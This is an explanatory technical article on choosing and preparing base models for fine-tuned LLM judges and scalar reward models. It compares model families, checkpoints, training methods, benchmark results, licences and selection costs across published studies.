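# Choosing and preparing base models for fine-tuned LLM judges

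## What a fine-tuned judge is and why people train one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a text piece by piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Developers need to know how good a model's answers are, but most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. Developers can pay people to evaluate the answers, which is slow and expensive, or they can use another language model, called a judge. A fine-tuned judge is an open model (anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training) that someone has trained further specifically to judge answers. Developers use judges to compare models, to pick the best of several answers, and to supply the reward when they train a new model.

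### One item from start to finish

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) includes an example in which older automatic metrics score the worse of two responses higher. According to the question, a band called the Rosslyn Mountain Boys released two albums of its own. The task is to work out how many it would have produced if it had made two more. Response 1 is "4", which is correct. Response 2 breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". The metrics count the words a response shares with a reference answer, which here is a full sentence that opens with the band's name. On BLEU, one of these metrics, Response 1 scores 0.00 and Response 2 scores 0.52.

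A judge reads the question and both responses as one text, together with a rubric, the written criteria for the decision. A rubric can be loose. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) told human graders to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length and order. They gave GPT-4 similar instructions. For the band question, JudgeLM writes two scores, 10 and 1. The response with the higher score wins, and equal scores would mean a tie. JudgeLM then writes a critique, which says that the second response is incomplete and answers nothing, while the first gives the right total. JudgeLM puts the scores first so that a user in a hurry can stop there, whereas GPT-4, in the set-up of Zheng and colleagues, explains before it decides.

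Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the whole operation as

$$(Q, R_1, R_2) \longrightarrow (C, \hat{V})$$

where $Q$ is the question, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the responses, $C$ is the critique (optional) and $\hat{V}$ is the verdict. The hat marks the verdict as the judge's estimate. The verdict that counts as correct, the gold label, is $V^*$.

In pairwise judging, the judge chooses the better of two responses. In pointwise judging, it scores one response at a time, say from 1 to 5. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so pairwise judging of ten models takes 45 comparisons per question, and a hundred models take 4,950. Pointwise judging takes only one judgment per response. But it can miss small differences, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Absolute scores also tend to shift more than pairwise choices when the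 judge model changes.

A scalar reward model usually starts from the same sort of language model as a fine-tuned judge, but an added output layer turns the question and one response into a single number. It writes no text, so it gives no critique, and users compare two responses by comparing their numbers. Researchers ran many of the cleanest experiments on choosing a base model with scalar reward models, and the base model that works best for those may not be the best for a judge that writes verdicts.

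### Training and scoring

The base model is the open model the builder starts from. It comes in several versions, called checkpoints. A pretrained checkpoint has only been trained to predict text. An instruction-tuned checkpoint has also been trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A reasoning checkpoint has also been trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

Training starts from items with gold labels, which come from people or from something checkable, such as the known answer to a maths problem. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to reproduce example outputs. These usually come from a stronger "teacher" model, which writes a critique and a verdict for each item, and the builder keeps the outputs whose verdict matches the gold label. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the teacher's bad outputs, training the judge to make a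 good output more likely relative to a bad one. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the judge needs no teacher text because it writes its own critiques and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label. JudgeLM used a simpler method than these, SFT on GPT-4's judgments, with GPT-4's scores in place of gold labels.

The usual measure for a pairwise judge is accuracy, the share of pairs on which its verdict matches the gold label. Consistent accuracy is stricter because the judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and gets credit only if it is right both times. A judge that always picks the first response has an accuracy of 50% and a consistent accuracy of zero, while one that picks at random has 50% and 25%. Much of the literature reports scores on RewardBench, a public test set of about 3,000 pairs in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety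 and reasoning.

### GPT-judge and its replacements

Fine-tuned judges are older than ChatGPT. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Human grading of the answers was costly, so the researchers also fine-tuned a judge, GPT-judge, from a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's closed model of the time, with 6.7 billion parameters (weights). GPT-judge read a question and one answer and labelled the answer true or false, without giving a critique. Its training examples included about 6,900 reference answers written by the researchers and about 15,500 model answers labelled by humans. On answers from models it had not seen in training, it matched the human label 90–96% of the time.

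That is a very good figure for answers similar to those in GPT-judge's training data. *WebGPT* (2021) presented a system that answers questions using a web browser. It used GPT-judge to evaluate plain GPT-3 models but used human graders for its own system, because that system's answers looked too different from the training data.

The larger problem was that OpenAI owned curie, the model underlying GPT-judge, and ran GPT-judge on its own servers. Other groups made their own copies by sending the published training data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, as *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) describes. On January 4, 2024, after six months' notice, OpenAI shut down curie. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it also shut down every model that customers had tuned through the original service.

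Researchers then took different approaches. The open replacement, allenai's *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B*, does the same job using Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with downloadable weights. Its makers intend it for scoring new models' answers to the original questions and warn that it may fail on new questions. *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* (2024) rebuilt the judge on Llama 3 8B Instruct, aiming for more than 90% accuracy. *LoFiT* (2024) dropped the tuned judge and instead prompted a fixed version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0314, with the reference answers to check against. *TruthFlow* (2025) also prompted GPT-4. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314 in March 2026, so LoFiT's grader is no longer available either. The truthfulness scores in these papers have the same name and use the same questions, but they come from different graders, so it would be rash to rank models across papers.

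The open replacement has at least been checked independently. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) collected human labels for 400 answers in each of five languages, all from models newer than Llama 2. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The replacement reached 0.71 in English and 0.20 in Basque. The team's own judge, trained on Gemma 2 9B with machine-translated data added, reached 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque. So the replacement still worked in English on newer models' answers to its own questions, but it was close to useless in Basque, which its English score alone would not have shown.

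### Prompted GPT-4 and the first open judges

By 2023 the best general models could judge without any special training. Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to judge six models' answers to 80 questions and compared its choices with those of 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time on the opening question of each conversation, and two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. The figures drop to 66% and 63% when ties are included and GPT-4's verdicts are treated as ties if they change with the order of the answers. GPT-4 still looks about as good as another person, but people often disagree on close calls.

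An appendix to the same paper has one of the earliest before-and-after tests of tuning an open model as a judge. Before tuning, the open chatbot Vicuna-13B gave the same verdict in both answer orders at most 16.2% of the time, and between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs were in the wrong format, depending on the prompt. The team trained it on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous chatbots. Consistency rose to 65.0% and format errors fell to zero. The tuned model matched users' votes 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, against 87% for GPT-4, and 56.8% when ties were included, well short of GPT-4.

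That result looks better than it is, for two reasons. The test votes came from the same website as the training votes, and the tuned model was a three-way classifier (first, second or tie) that wrote no text, so it could not make a format error.

Open judges that write text followed the same year. PandaLM started from Meta's LLaMA, and Prometheus graded responses against a rubric supplied by the user. JudgeLM came in sizes from 7 to 33 billion parameters and was trained on 100,000 items that GPT-4 had judged, with some techniques to reduce bias. Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM agrees with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time and compare this with 82% agreement between humans. This is a poor comparison because a model trained to copy GPT-4 should agree with it, and that agreement doesn't measure how often the model agrees with people.

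### Train a judge or prompt a general model?

The most obvious reason to train a judge is to lower the cost of evaluation. The 7-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM judges 5,000 pairs of responses in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors. A company that runs the judge on its own machines also avoids sending customer conversations to an outside firm. Citing earlier work, Singh and colleagues say that fine-tuned judges match larger prompted models and resist common biases better, but their own experiments show that these judges generalize poorly to new questions and to responses from newer models.

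Anyone who keeps a copy of an open judge's weights can rerun an evaluation with the same model years later, while a closed model is available only as long as its provider keeps it running. OpenAI has scheduled gpt-4-0613 and GPT-4 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o for January 14, 2027. Tuning a closed model, as Lin and colleagues did, is also becoming harder. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. Existing tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base model.

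The main advantages of prompting are low effort and flexibility. A prompted judge needs no training data, and its owner can change the rubric by editing the prompt. It also improves whenever a better general model comes out. It still needs checking, though. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) tested 11 prompted models on 20 datasets with human labels and found that reliability varied widely with the property being graded and the expertise of the human graders.

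A middle option, which has become much more attractive since 2023, is to prompt an open model without training it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) uses this approach to grade whether generated texts stayed faithful to their input data. The team labelled 540 examples by hand to tune the prompt and another 108 to test it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels but cost too much to run on everything, so the team chose Kimi, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, as the best balance of agreement and price.

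A builder who stays with open models gives up some general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on a general capability index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. By this measure, the best open model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

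A lag of just three to six months weakens the old argument that only a closed model is good enough to judge. But both estimates are of general ability, not judging, and they describe the largest open models. The judges in this section mostly have between 7 and 33 billion parameters, because that is what a research group can afford to train and run, and models of that size are further behind. The argument for training is therefore strongest when there are many outputs to judge and the task doesn't change. For a few thousand judgments on a rubric that may change next month, prompting is probably the better choice.

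### The order of decisions

The builder first decides whether to train at all, and needs a few hundred items with human labels to decide sensibly. The builder prompts a strong closed model and a strong open one and counts how often each agrees with the human labels. If neither is good enough, or the good one costs too much at full volume, the builder chooses a model family to fine-tune, then a checkpoint and a size that the available hardware can run.

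Next, the builder gathers training data, and the kind needed depends on what the judge should write. A judge that writes critiques needs a teacher to write examples for SFT or DPO, while a judge that outputs only a verdict can learn from labels alone. The data also limits the choice of training method. After training, the builder compares the judge's verdicts with human ratings kept out of the training set, runs the judge on public test sets, and checks for biases such as a preference for the first answer. The builder has to repeat the comparison with human ratings whenever the judge evaluates a new generation of models, and a bad result can mean changing the data or the base model.

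## Choosing the model family

For a long time, most teams that trained an evaluator started from Llama. In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard were built on Meta's Llama 3 models. Several groups have since compared base models while keeping the training recipe fixed. The choice of family matters a good deal, but the best one depends on the training method, the data and what the evaluator is for.

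### Forty models, the same data

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of base models, but it covers scalar reward models, which output a score instead of a written judgment. It compares 40 chat models from ten publishers, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, each trained in two ways, using two kinds of annotation on the same responses.

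The first method, Bradley-Terry, learns from pairs in which an annotator preferred one response. The model gives each response a reward $r$, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. The second method, regression, trains the model to predict ratings for several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. A weighted sum then turns those ratings into one reward. For every model and both methods, the team tried ten learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights).

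The table compares the Llama model in each size group with the best model in that group, by RewardBench accuracy.

| Size group | Method | Llama | Best model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Regression | Llama 3.2 1B, 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 78.6 | 10.8 |
| Under 3B | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 1B, 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B, 69.9 | 14.3 |
| 3B to 6B | Regression | Llama 3.2 3B, 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B, 80.8 | 3.1 |
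| 3B to 6B | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.2 3B, 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B, 70.5 | 13.6 |
| 6B and over | Regression | Llama 3.1 8B, 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B, 88.1 | 4.9 |
| 6B and over | Bradley-Terry | Llama 3.1 8B, 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B, 76.1 | 7.4 |

The paper's headline gain of "3% to 14%" comes from this comparison and is measured in percentage points. The 14 is a bit inflated, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and the Llama model it beats has 1.2 billion. The 3B rows are a fairer test because the two models are almost the same size. In those rows, Qwen2.5 wins by 13.6 points with one training method and by only 3.1 with the other.

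The training method can also greatly change how the models rank. Falcon3 10B came third of 40 with regression, at 85.9. With Bradley-Terry it scored 57.7, which put it in the bottom quarter and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry, so some of the low Bradley-Terry scores probably reflect training runs that went wrong. Qwen2.5 7B came second with regression and first with Bradley-Terry, which makes it the safest choice in this set.

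### Predicting the winner from benchmarks

Training 40 models is expensive, so Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether published benchmark scores could have predicted which models would do best. They correlated the final reward model scores with scores on 33 common benchmarks and with facts such as parameter count. Several correlations were 0.8 or higher. The most consistent predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool models.

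A correlation of 0.8 sounds good enough to choose by. To check, the team measured how many of the truly best models a benchmark would have put on a shortlist:

$$\text{coverage at } k = \frac{|B_k \cap R_k|}{k}$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of the $k$ best models on the benchmark, $R_k$ is the set of the $k$ best on RewardBench after training, and the numerator counts the models in both. If a benchmark's top five includes two of the top five on RewardBench, coverage is 0.4. Picking five of 40 models at random would give 0.125 on average. Most benchmarks had such low coverage at small $k$ that the paper plots only those with at least 0.4 at $k=5$ and 0.7 at $k=10$.

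The correlation is high because the 40 models differ so much. Their regression scores range from 53.9 to 88.1, and almost any benchmark can separate a half-billion-parameter model from a 9-billion one. Builders need help choosing among the top models, where the fifth-best and eighth-best are 1.5 points apart, so a little noise in the benchmark can change their order.

Combining benchmarks worked better than using the single most correlated one, raising coverage by an average of 18% across shortlists of five to ten models. The team fitted an elastic net, a form of linear regression that pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. Five inputs had nonzero weights: two coding tests (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), a test of recognising toxic text (ToxiGen), a test of following precise instructions (IFEval), and the number of parameters.

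This formula would probably do worse on new models, because the researchers used cross-validation to choose its settings but then fitted it to all 40 models and measured coverage on those same models. Its average error was 3.2 points, nearly as large as the 3.9-point spread among the top five in the regression results. Adding estimates of what each model had read in pretraining cut the error to 1.7 points, but that requires scoring up to a million documents with the candidate models. The formula's five inputs also look a lot like RewardBench, where 69% of the reasoning items are about code. A team that needs a judge of medical summaries has little reason to care about HumanEval+. The formula is good for narrowing 40 candidates to ten, but a builder can do nearly as well by dropping the old and small models.

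### Four judges from one recipe

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *M-Prometheus* with judges that write critiques and verdicts. To build a multilingual judge, they applied the training recipe of Prometheus 2, an English judge trained on GPT-4's critiques, to four instruction-tuned models. They then kept Qwen2.5 7B and varied the training data.

The table shows the results of both experiments. MM-Eval is a set of response pairs in up to 18 languages, mostly written by native speakers. M-RewardBench is RewardBench translated into 23 languages. The columns for these two benchmarks and RewardBench show accuracy in percent. The LitEval column shows how well the judge's ranking of literary translations correlates with a human ranking. For the last column, the judge picks the best of 30 answers from a small model. The figure is the expected win rate of that pick against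 the model's ordinary answer, so 50 means the pick is no better than the ordinary answer.

| Base model and data | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench | LitEval | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, English data | 54.3 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 0.07 | 61.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B, English data | 62.6 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 0.24 | 63.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, English data | 59.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 0.25 | 60.5 |
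| Qwen2.5 7B, English data | 64.6 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 0.28 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plus translation ratings | 67.5 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 0.42 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plus 3 languages, translated | 62.8 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 0.22 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plus 3 languages, native | 64.8 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 0.32 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plus 5 languages, native | 66.2 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 0.34 | 66.1 |

Replacing Mistral, the base of Prometheus 2, with Qwen2.5 added almost 14 points on M-RewardBench. Part of that gain may be because Mistral came out nine months before Qwen2.5. EuroLLM and Aya were designed for many languages and pretrained on a larger share of non-English text, yet Qwen2.5 beat both on everything except picking the best of 30. So a builder can't choose a multilingual base model by its list of languages alone.

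Before the English training, Qwen2.5 7B scores 66.1, 78.0 and 78.2 on the three accuracy tests, almost the same as afterward, so most of its lead on those tests probably didn't come from the training. The training improved its ranking of translations, where the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.28, and its ability to pick the best of 30.

The lower half of the table compares data written directly in each language ("native") with data machine-translated from English. Native data gave better results on every test except M-RewardBench, which is translated and so favours a judge trained on translations. The clearest gaps are on LitEval (0.32 against 0.22), MM-Eval and best of 30. The RewardBench gap is about one point on 3,000 pairs, which could be due to chance. Increasing the number of languages from three to five improved results on every test except best of 30.

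The released M-Prometheus judges were trained on both the native data in five languages and the translation ratings. In the next table, each pair of figures lists the unmodified Qwen2.5 model first and the tuned judge second.

| Size | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench | LitEval | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 57.9 → 63.8 | 66.7 → 68.3 | 69.4 → 70.3 | 0.15 → 0.41 | 54.3 → 63.0 |
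| 7B | 66.1 → 69.7 | 78.0 → 77.5 | 78.2 → 76.8 | 0.18 → 0.44 | 55.9 → 66.4 |
| 14B | 68.2 → 77.3 | 80.8 → 79.5 | 82.4 → 79.7 | 0.31 → 0.48 | 54.6 → 64.4 |

Training improved the 3B judge on every test but lowered the 7B and 14B judges' scores on RewardBench and its translated version. The 7B losses are small, but the 14B judge lost 2.7 points on RewardBench, which is harder to attribute to chance. For ordinary English chat, the original 14B model would have been a better judge than the trained one. For literary translation, training was clearly worthwhile at all three sizes.

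### Maths, safety and the effect of the data

A model family's strengths and weaknesses tend to survive training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 scalar reward models with a Bradley-Terry loss while building *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. On most items in the new benchmark, the evaluator must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing earns 25%. They trained on two preference datasets, Tulu (270,000 pairs) and Skywork (80,000 pairs), separately and together. Each score in the table is the best for that combination of model and data.

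| Base model | Average, Tulu data | Average, Skywork data | Average, both | Maths, both | Safety, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 | 67.8 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 | 69.9 | 88.4 |

In maths, the 7B Qwen reward model matched models ten times its size. It scored 71.6 against 69.9, a lead of only about three of the 183 questions. Malik and colleagues connect this result to the strength of Qwen's chat models in maths. Qwen's lead over Llama 8B, about 18 questions, is more solid, as is Llama's lead in safety, almost 10 points on 450 prompts. A team that grades maths homework could therefore reasonably choose a different family from one that screens for dangerous answers.

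In the first three columns of scores, Llama 8B beats Qwen 7B by about six points with either dataset alone, but Qwen is ahead by half a point with both together. That half-point lead is too small to be meaningful, since two runs that the paper lists with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1.

Training settings can matter as much as the model family. With one base model (Tulu 3 8B SFT) and one dataset, the average ranged from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. That range of nearly 14 points is as large as the largest family effect in Ahrabian's table. A comparison that trains every candidate at one learning rate may mostly measure which model suits that rate.

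### When the evaluator will train another model

A scalar reward model can get the best test score and still work poorly for training another model. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models they had built to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that shifts a model towards answers with higher rewards. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

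Nine reasonably good reward models, built on Tulu models and trained on matching prompts, raised the policy model's score to between 59.5 and 60.7. The choice among them made almost no difference, even though their own RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2, from 69.4 to 72.9, but raised the policy model's score only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Of these three, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score produced the smallest gain.

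This is surprising because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained checkpoint and differ only in later training. "Same family" is therefore too loose a rule, and the reward model should come from the same line of chat models as the model it will train. The evidence comes from three reward models built on one base and used to train one model. The team tested only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), which excluded Qwen.

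Lineage didn't matter when the same reward models picked the best of 16 finished answers, and the Llama-based ones did best. Nobody has shown that the PPO problem also affects judges that write verdicts, but a team that plans to use a judge's verdicts as rewards should test for it before the main run.

Reward models also inherit preferences from their base models. Malik and colleagues found that they slightly favour text from their own base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, also found differences in values. They had ten leading scalar reward models score every word in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher, while Llama-based models favoured words about achievement and independence, such as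 "freedom". The effect was medium-sized, appeared in the pretrained checkpoints too, and persisted when the team trained its own reward models on identical data. One-word answers are very different from real responses, so it's unclear how often this bias would change a verdict. It would matter most in judging advice or fiction, where there is no correct answer to check against.

### What is known about newer models

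All the training comparisons so far used models from late 2023 to late 2024. Their makers have since replaced nearly all of them, and there is little evidence on the replacements. No published comparison seems to train Gemma 4 or OpenAI's gpt-oss as a judge alongside other families. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (March 2026) still built its judges of research papers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, along with the newer Qwen3.

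The best recent evidence comes from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tuned Meta's Llama 4 Scout and three sizes of Qwen3.5 as pairwise judges. All were tuned with LoRA, a form of SFT that reduces compute by training only a small set of added weights. The labels came from 17 public datasets and were a mix of human preferences, AI preferences and checkable answers. The table shows accuracy on pairs kept out of training.

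| Training | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| All training pairs (about 37,500) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |

Before training, Scout was level with Qwen3.5 9B. After full training, it was five points behind and below even the 4B model, although Scout is many times larger. Testing models before training can therefore mislead about which will be the best judge after training. The small training runs barely improved the models, but the four models ranked in the same order as in the full runs. That is encouraging for using small pilot runs to choose a model, though four models is a small sample.

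A newer model from the same family isn't always a better judge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, describes a search for a judge to use in training. The team already had Qwen3-235B, which was accurate but needed four server nodes. They tested two newer, smaller Qwen models without fine-tuning them. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one node, matched the old judge on RewardBench 2 (76.5 against 76.1) and beat it on JudgeBench (84.0 against 77.5). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored slightly higher than the old judge on JudgeBench, but only 65.5 on RewardBench 2. Half of that shortfall came from the Ties category, where several answers are equally right and the judge shouldn't favour one over another.

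Reports on gpt-oss-120b as a judge conflict. *RPRA* (2026) replaced Llama 3.3 70B with it as an untuned judge and found it much less suitable, because it gave many responses the same score and produced garbled output with stray reasoning tokens. This was an impression from using the model, not a measurement of its agreement with people, and the garbling could have come from how the team ran it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, used the same model's verdicts as gold labels. Tuning Qwen3 judges on those verdicts greatly increased their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, but that is weak evidence that they agree with people.

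Old rankings of named models are therefore of little use now. Qwen3.5 has done well so far, but nobody has compared it with Gemma 4 by tuning both on the same data. The criteria that a family weights most heavily can also change between releases. Among the untuned judges that Cao and colleagues studied, Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. The general findings should last longer because they don't depend on a particular release. Other models can often beat the popular default, and the rankings change with the method and the data. Ahrabian's five-input formula would need refitting because recent models' scores are bunched near the top of the coding tests it uses.

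### A selection procedure

The easiest step is to rule out models without running them, which takes an afternoon. Licences are the first thing to check, and they can differ within a family. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) lists Qwen2.5 models up to 32B under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, but according to Malik and colleagues the 72B version has Qwen's own licence. Most of the Mistral and IBM Granite models in common use are under Apache 2.0, and Microsoft's Phi-4 is under the similarly permissive MIT licence, while Gemma 2 and Llama 3 have Google's and Meta's own terms. The builder should read the licence of the exact checkpoint, especially the clauses on commercial use and on using the model's output to train other models.

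Context length, the amount of text a model can read at once, rules out more candidates. A pairwise judge has to fit the rubric, the question, both responses and its own critique. Gemma 2 9B, the winner of Ahrabian's regression comparison, can take about 8,000 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word), which is too few to compare two long reports. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 27B model needs 54 GB of memory just to load, and ordinary full training needs several times that. A model such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion parameters for each token but still has to hold all 35 billion in memory. Language is the one requirement that needs testing, given how EuroLLM and Aya did.

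Next, the builder tests the five or so remaining models, before any fine-tuning, on labelled items from the actual task. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, show how to do this cheaply. They combined seven open models with 80 prompts and other settings to make 4,480 candidate judges. They tested all the candidates on 400 human-labelled comparisons, then the best 1,200 candidates on 1,200 comparisons, and finally the best 400 on 3,548. The whole search cost about $2,000, or 45 cents per candidate. The output format mattered almost as much as the model, so it is worth testing each model with several prompts. Llama 3 models did better than Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 in this search, the reverse of Ahrabian's result, which is a good reason not to choose the base model for a writing judge by reward model scores.

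Running the models costs very little. Testing 500 items with three prompts in both response orders takes 3,000 calls per model. With 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per call, the total is about $1.50 for gpt-oss-120b and under $30 for GPT-5.4, a closed model worth including for comparison, at the prices in *Reliability without Validity* (2026). Labeling is the larger expense, because 500 labels at three minutes per item take one person 25 hours.

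Five hundred items are enough to tell good models from bad ones, but not to rank models of similar accuracy. If $d$ is the share of items on which exactly one of two models is right, and $n$ is the number of items, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d = 0.2$ and $n = 500$, this is 2 percentage points, so a gap below about 4 points could easily be due to chance. The builder should keep all the close candidates, plus one from another family that looked slightly worse, in case it trains better, as the Qwen3.5 models did compared with Scout.

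The last step is to train two or three finalists on a sample of the real training data, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU-hours for roughly 800 training runs, or at most 5.6 hours per run on a mid-range 48 GB card. At that rate, testing ten learning rates on each of three finalists would take about 170 GPU-hours, or a day on an eight-card server. Their models were small scalar reward models trained on a small dataset, so a larger judge that learns to write critiques will need more compute. Trying three or four widely spaced learning rates first saves most of the GPU time. If the judge will supply rewards, one finalist should come from the same lineage as the model it will train, and the trials should include a short reinforcement learning run.

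The pilot should also test each finalist without fine-tuning, using its best prompt, because training may not improve on it. The 14B M-Prometheus judge, for example, did not beat its original model on RewardBench. If the same happens on the builder's own items, the builder should try different data before paying for a full run.

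## Choosing the checkpoint and the size

Each model family comes in several sizes, and each size usually has a pretrained checkpoint and at least one instruction-tuned (chat) checkpoint. Builders usually choose the instruction-tuned checkpoint in the largest size their hardware can train. The instruction-tuned checkpoint is a reasonable default, but the largest size is often a waste of money.

### One model at successive stages of training

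After pretraining, a chat model typically goes through SFT, then DPO, then sometimes reinforcement learning. Companies rarely release the checkpoints in between, but the Allen Institute for AI released them for Tulu 3, a chat model built on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Ahrabian and colleagues trained a scalar reward model from each checkpoint, and from two other chat models built on the same pretrained model, Meta's Instruct version and Hermes 3. The table shows RewardBench accuracy, overall and by category.

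| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 after RL (final) | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
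| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

The judge fine-tuned from the pretrained checkpoint scores at least seven points below those fine-tuned from the other checkpoints. Nearly all of that gap comes from safety and harder chat, and on ordinary chat it does as well as the others.

More surprisingly, the Tulu scores fall after SFT. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the later stages focus on matching human preferences and slightly damage other abilities. Reasoning falls most, which is odd because Tulu's RL stage rewards correct maths answers. They point out that most of RewardBench's reasoning items test code instead, but that can't be the main explanation because 5.7 of the 7.3 points were lost during DPO, before the RL stage began. Another possibility is that DPO and RL make a model better at writing good answers but worse at telling them from bad ones, which a chat model rarely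 has to do. There is no direct evidence for either idea.

This evidence also comes from only one series of checkpoints, and the reward models were all trained on one small dataset. Meta's Instruct model also went through DPO, yet it scores within a point of Tulu's SFT checkpoint.

Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same checkpoints with a different loss and much more data, and the decline mostly disappeared. These are their best RewardBench 2 scores for each starting checkpoint.

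| Starting checkpoint | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | – | – | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after RL (final) | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

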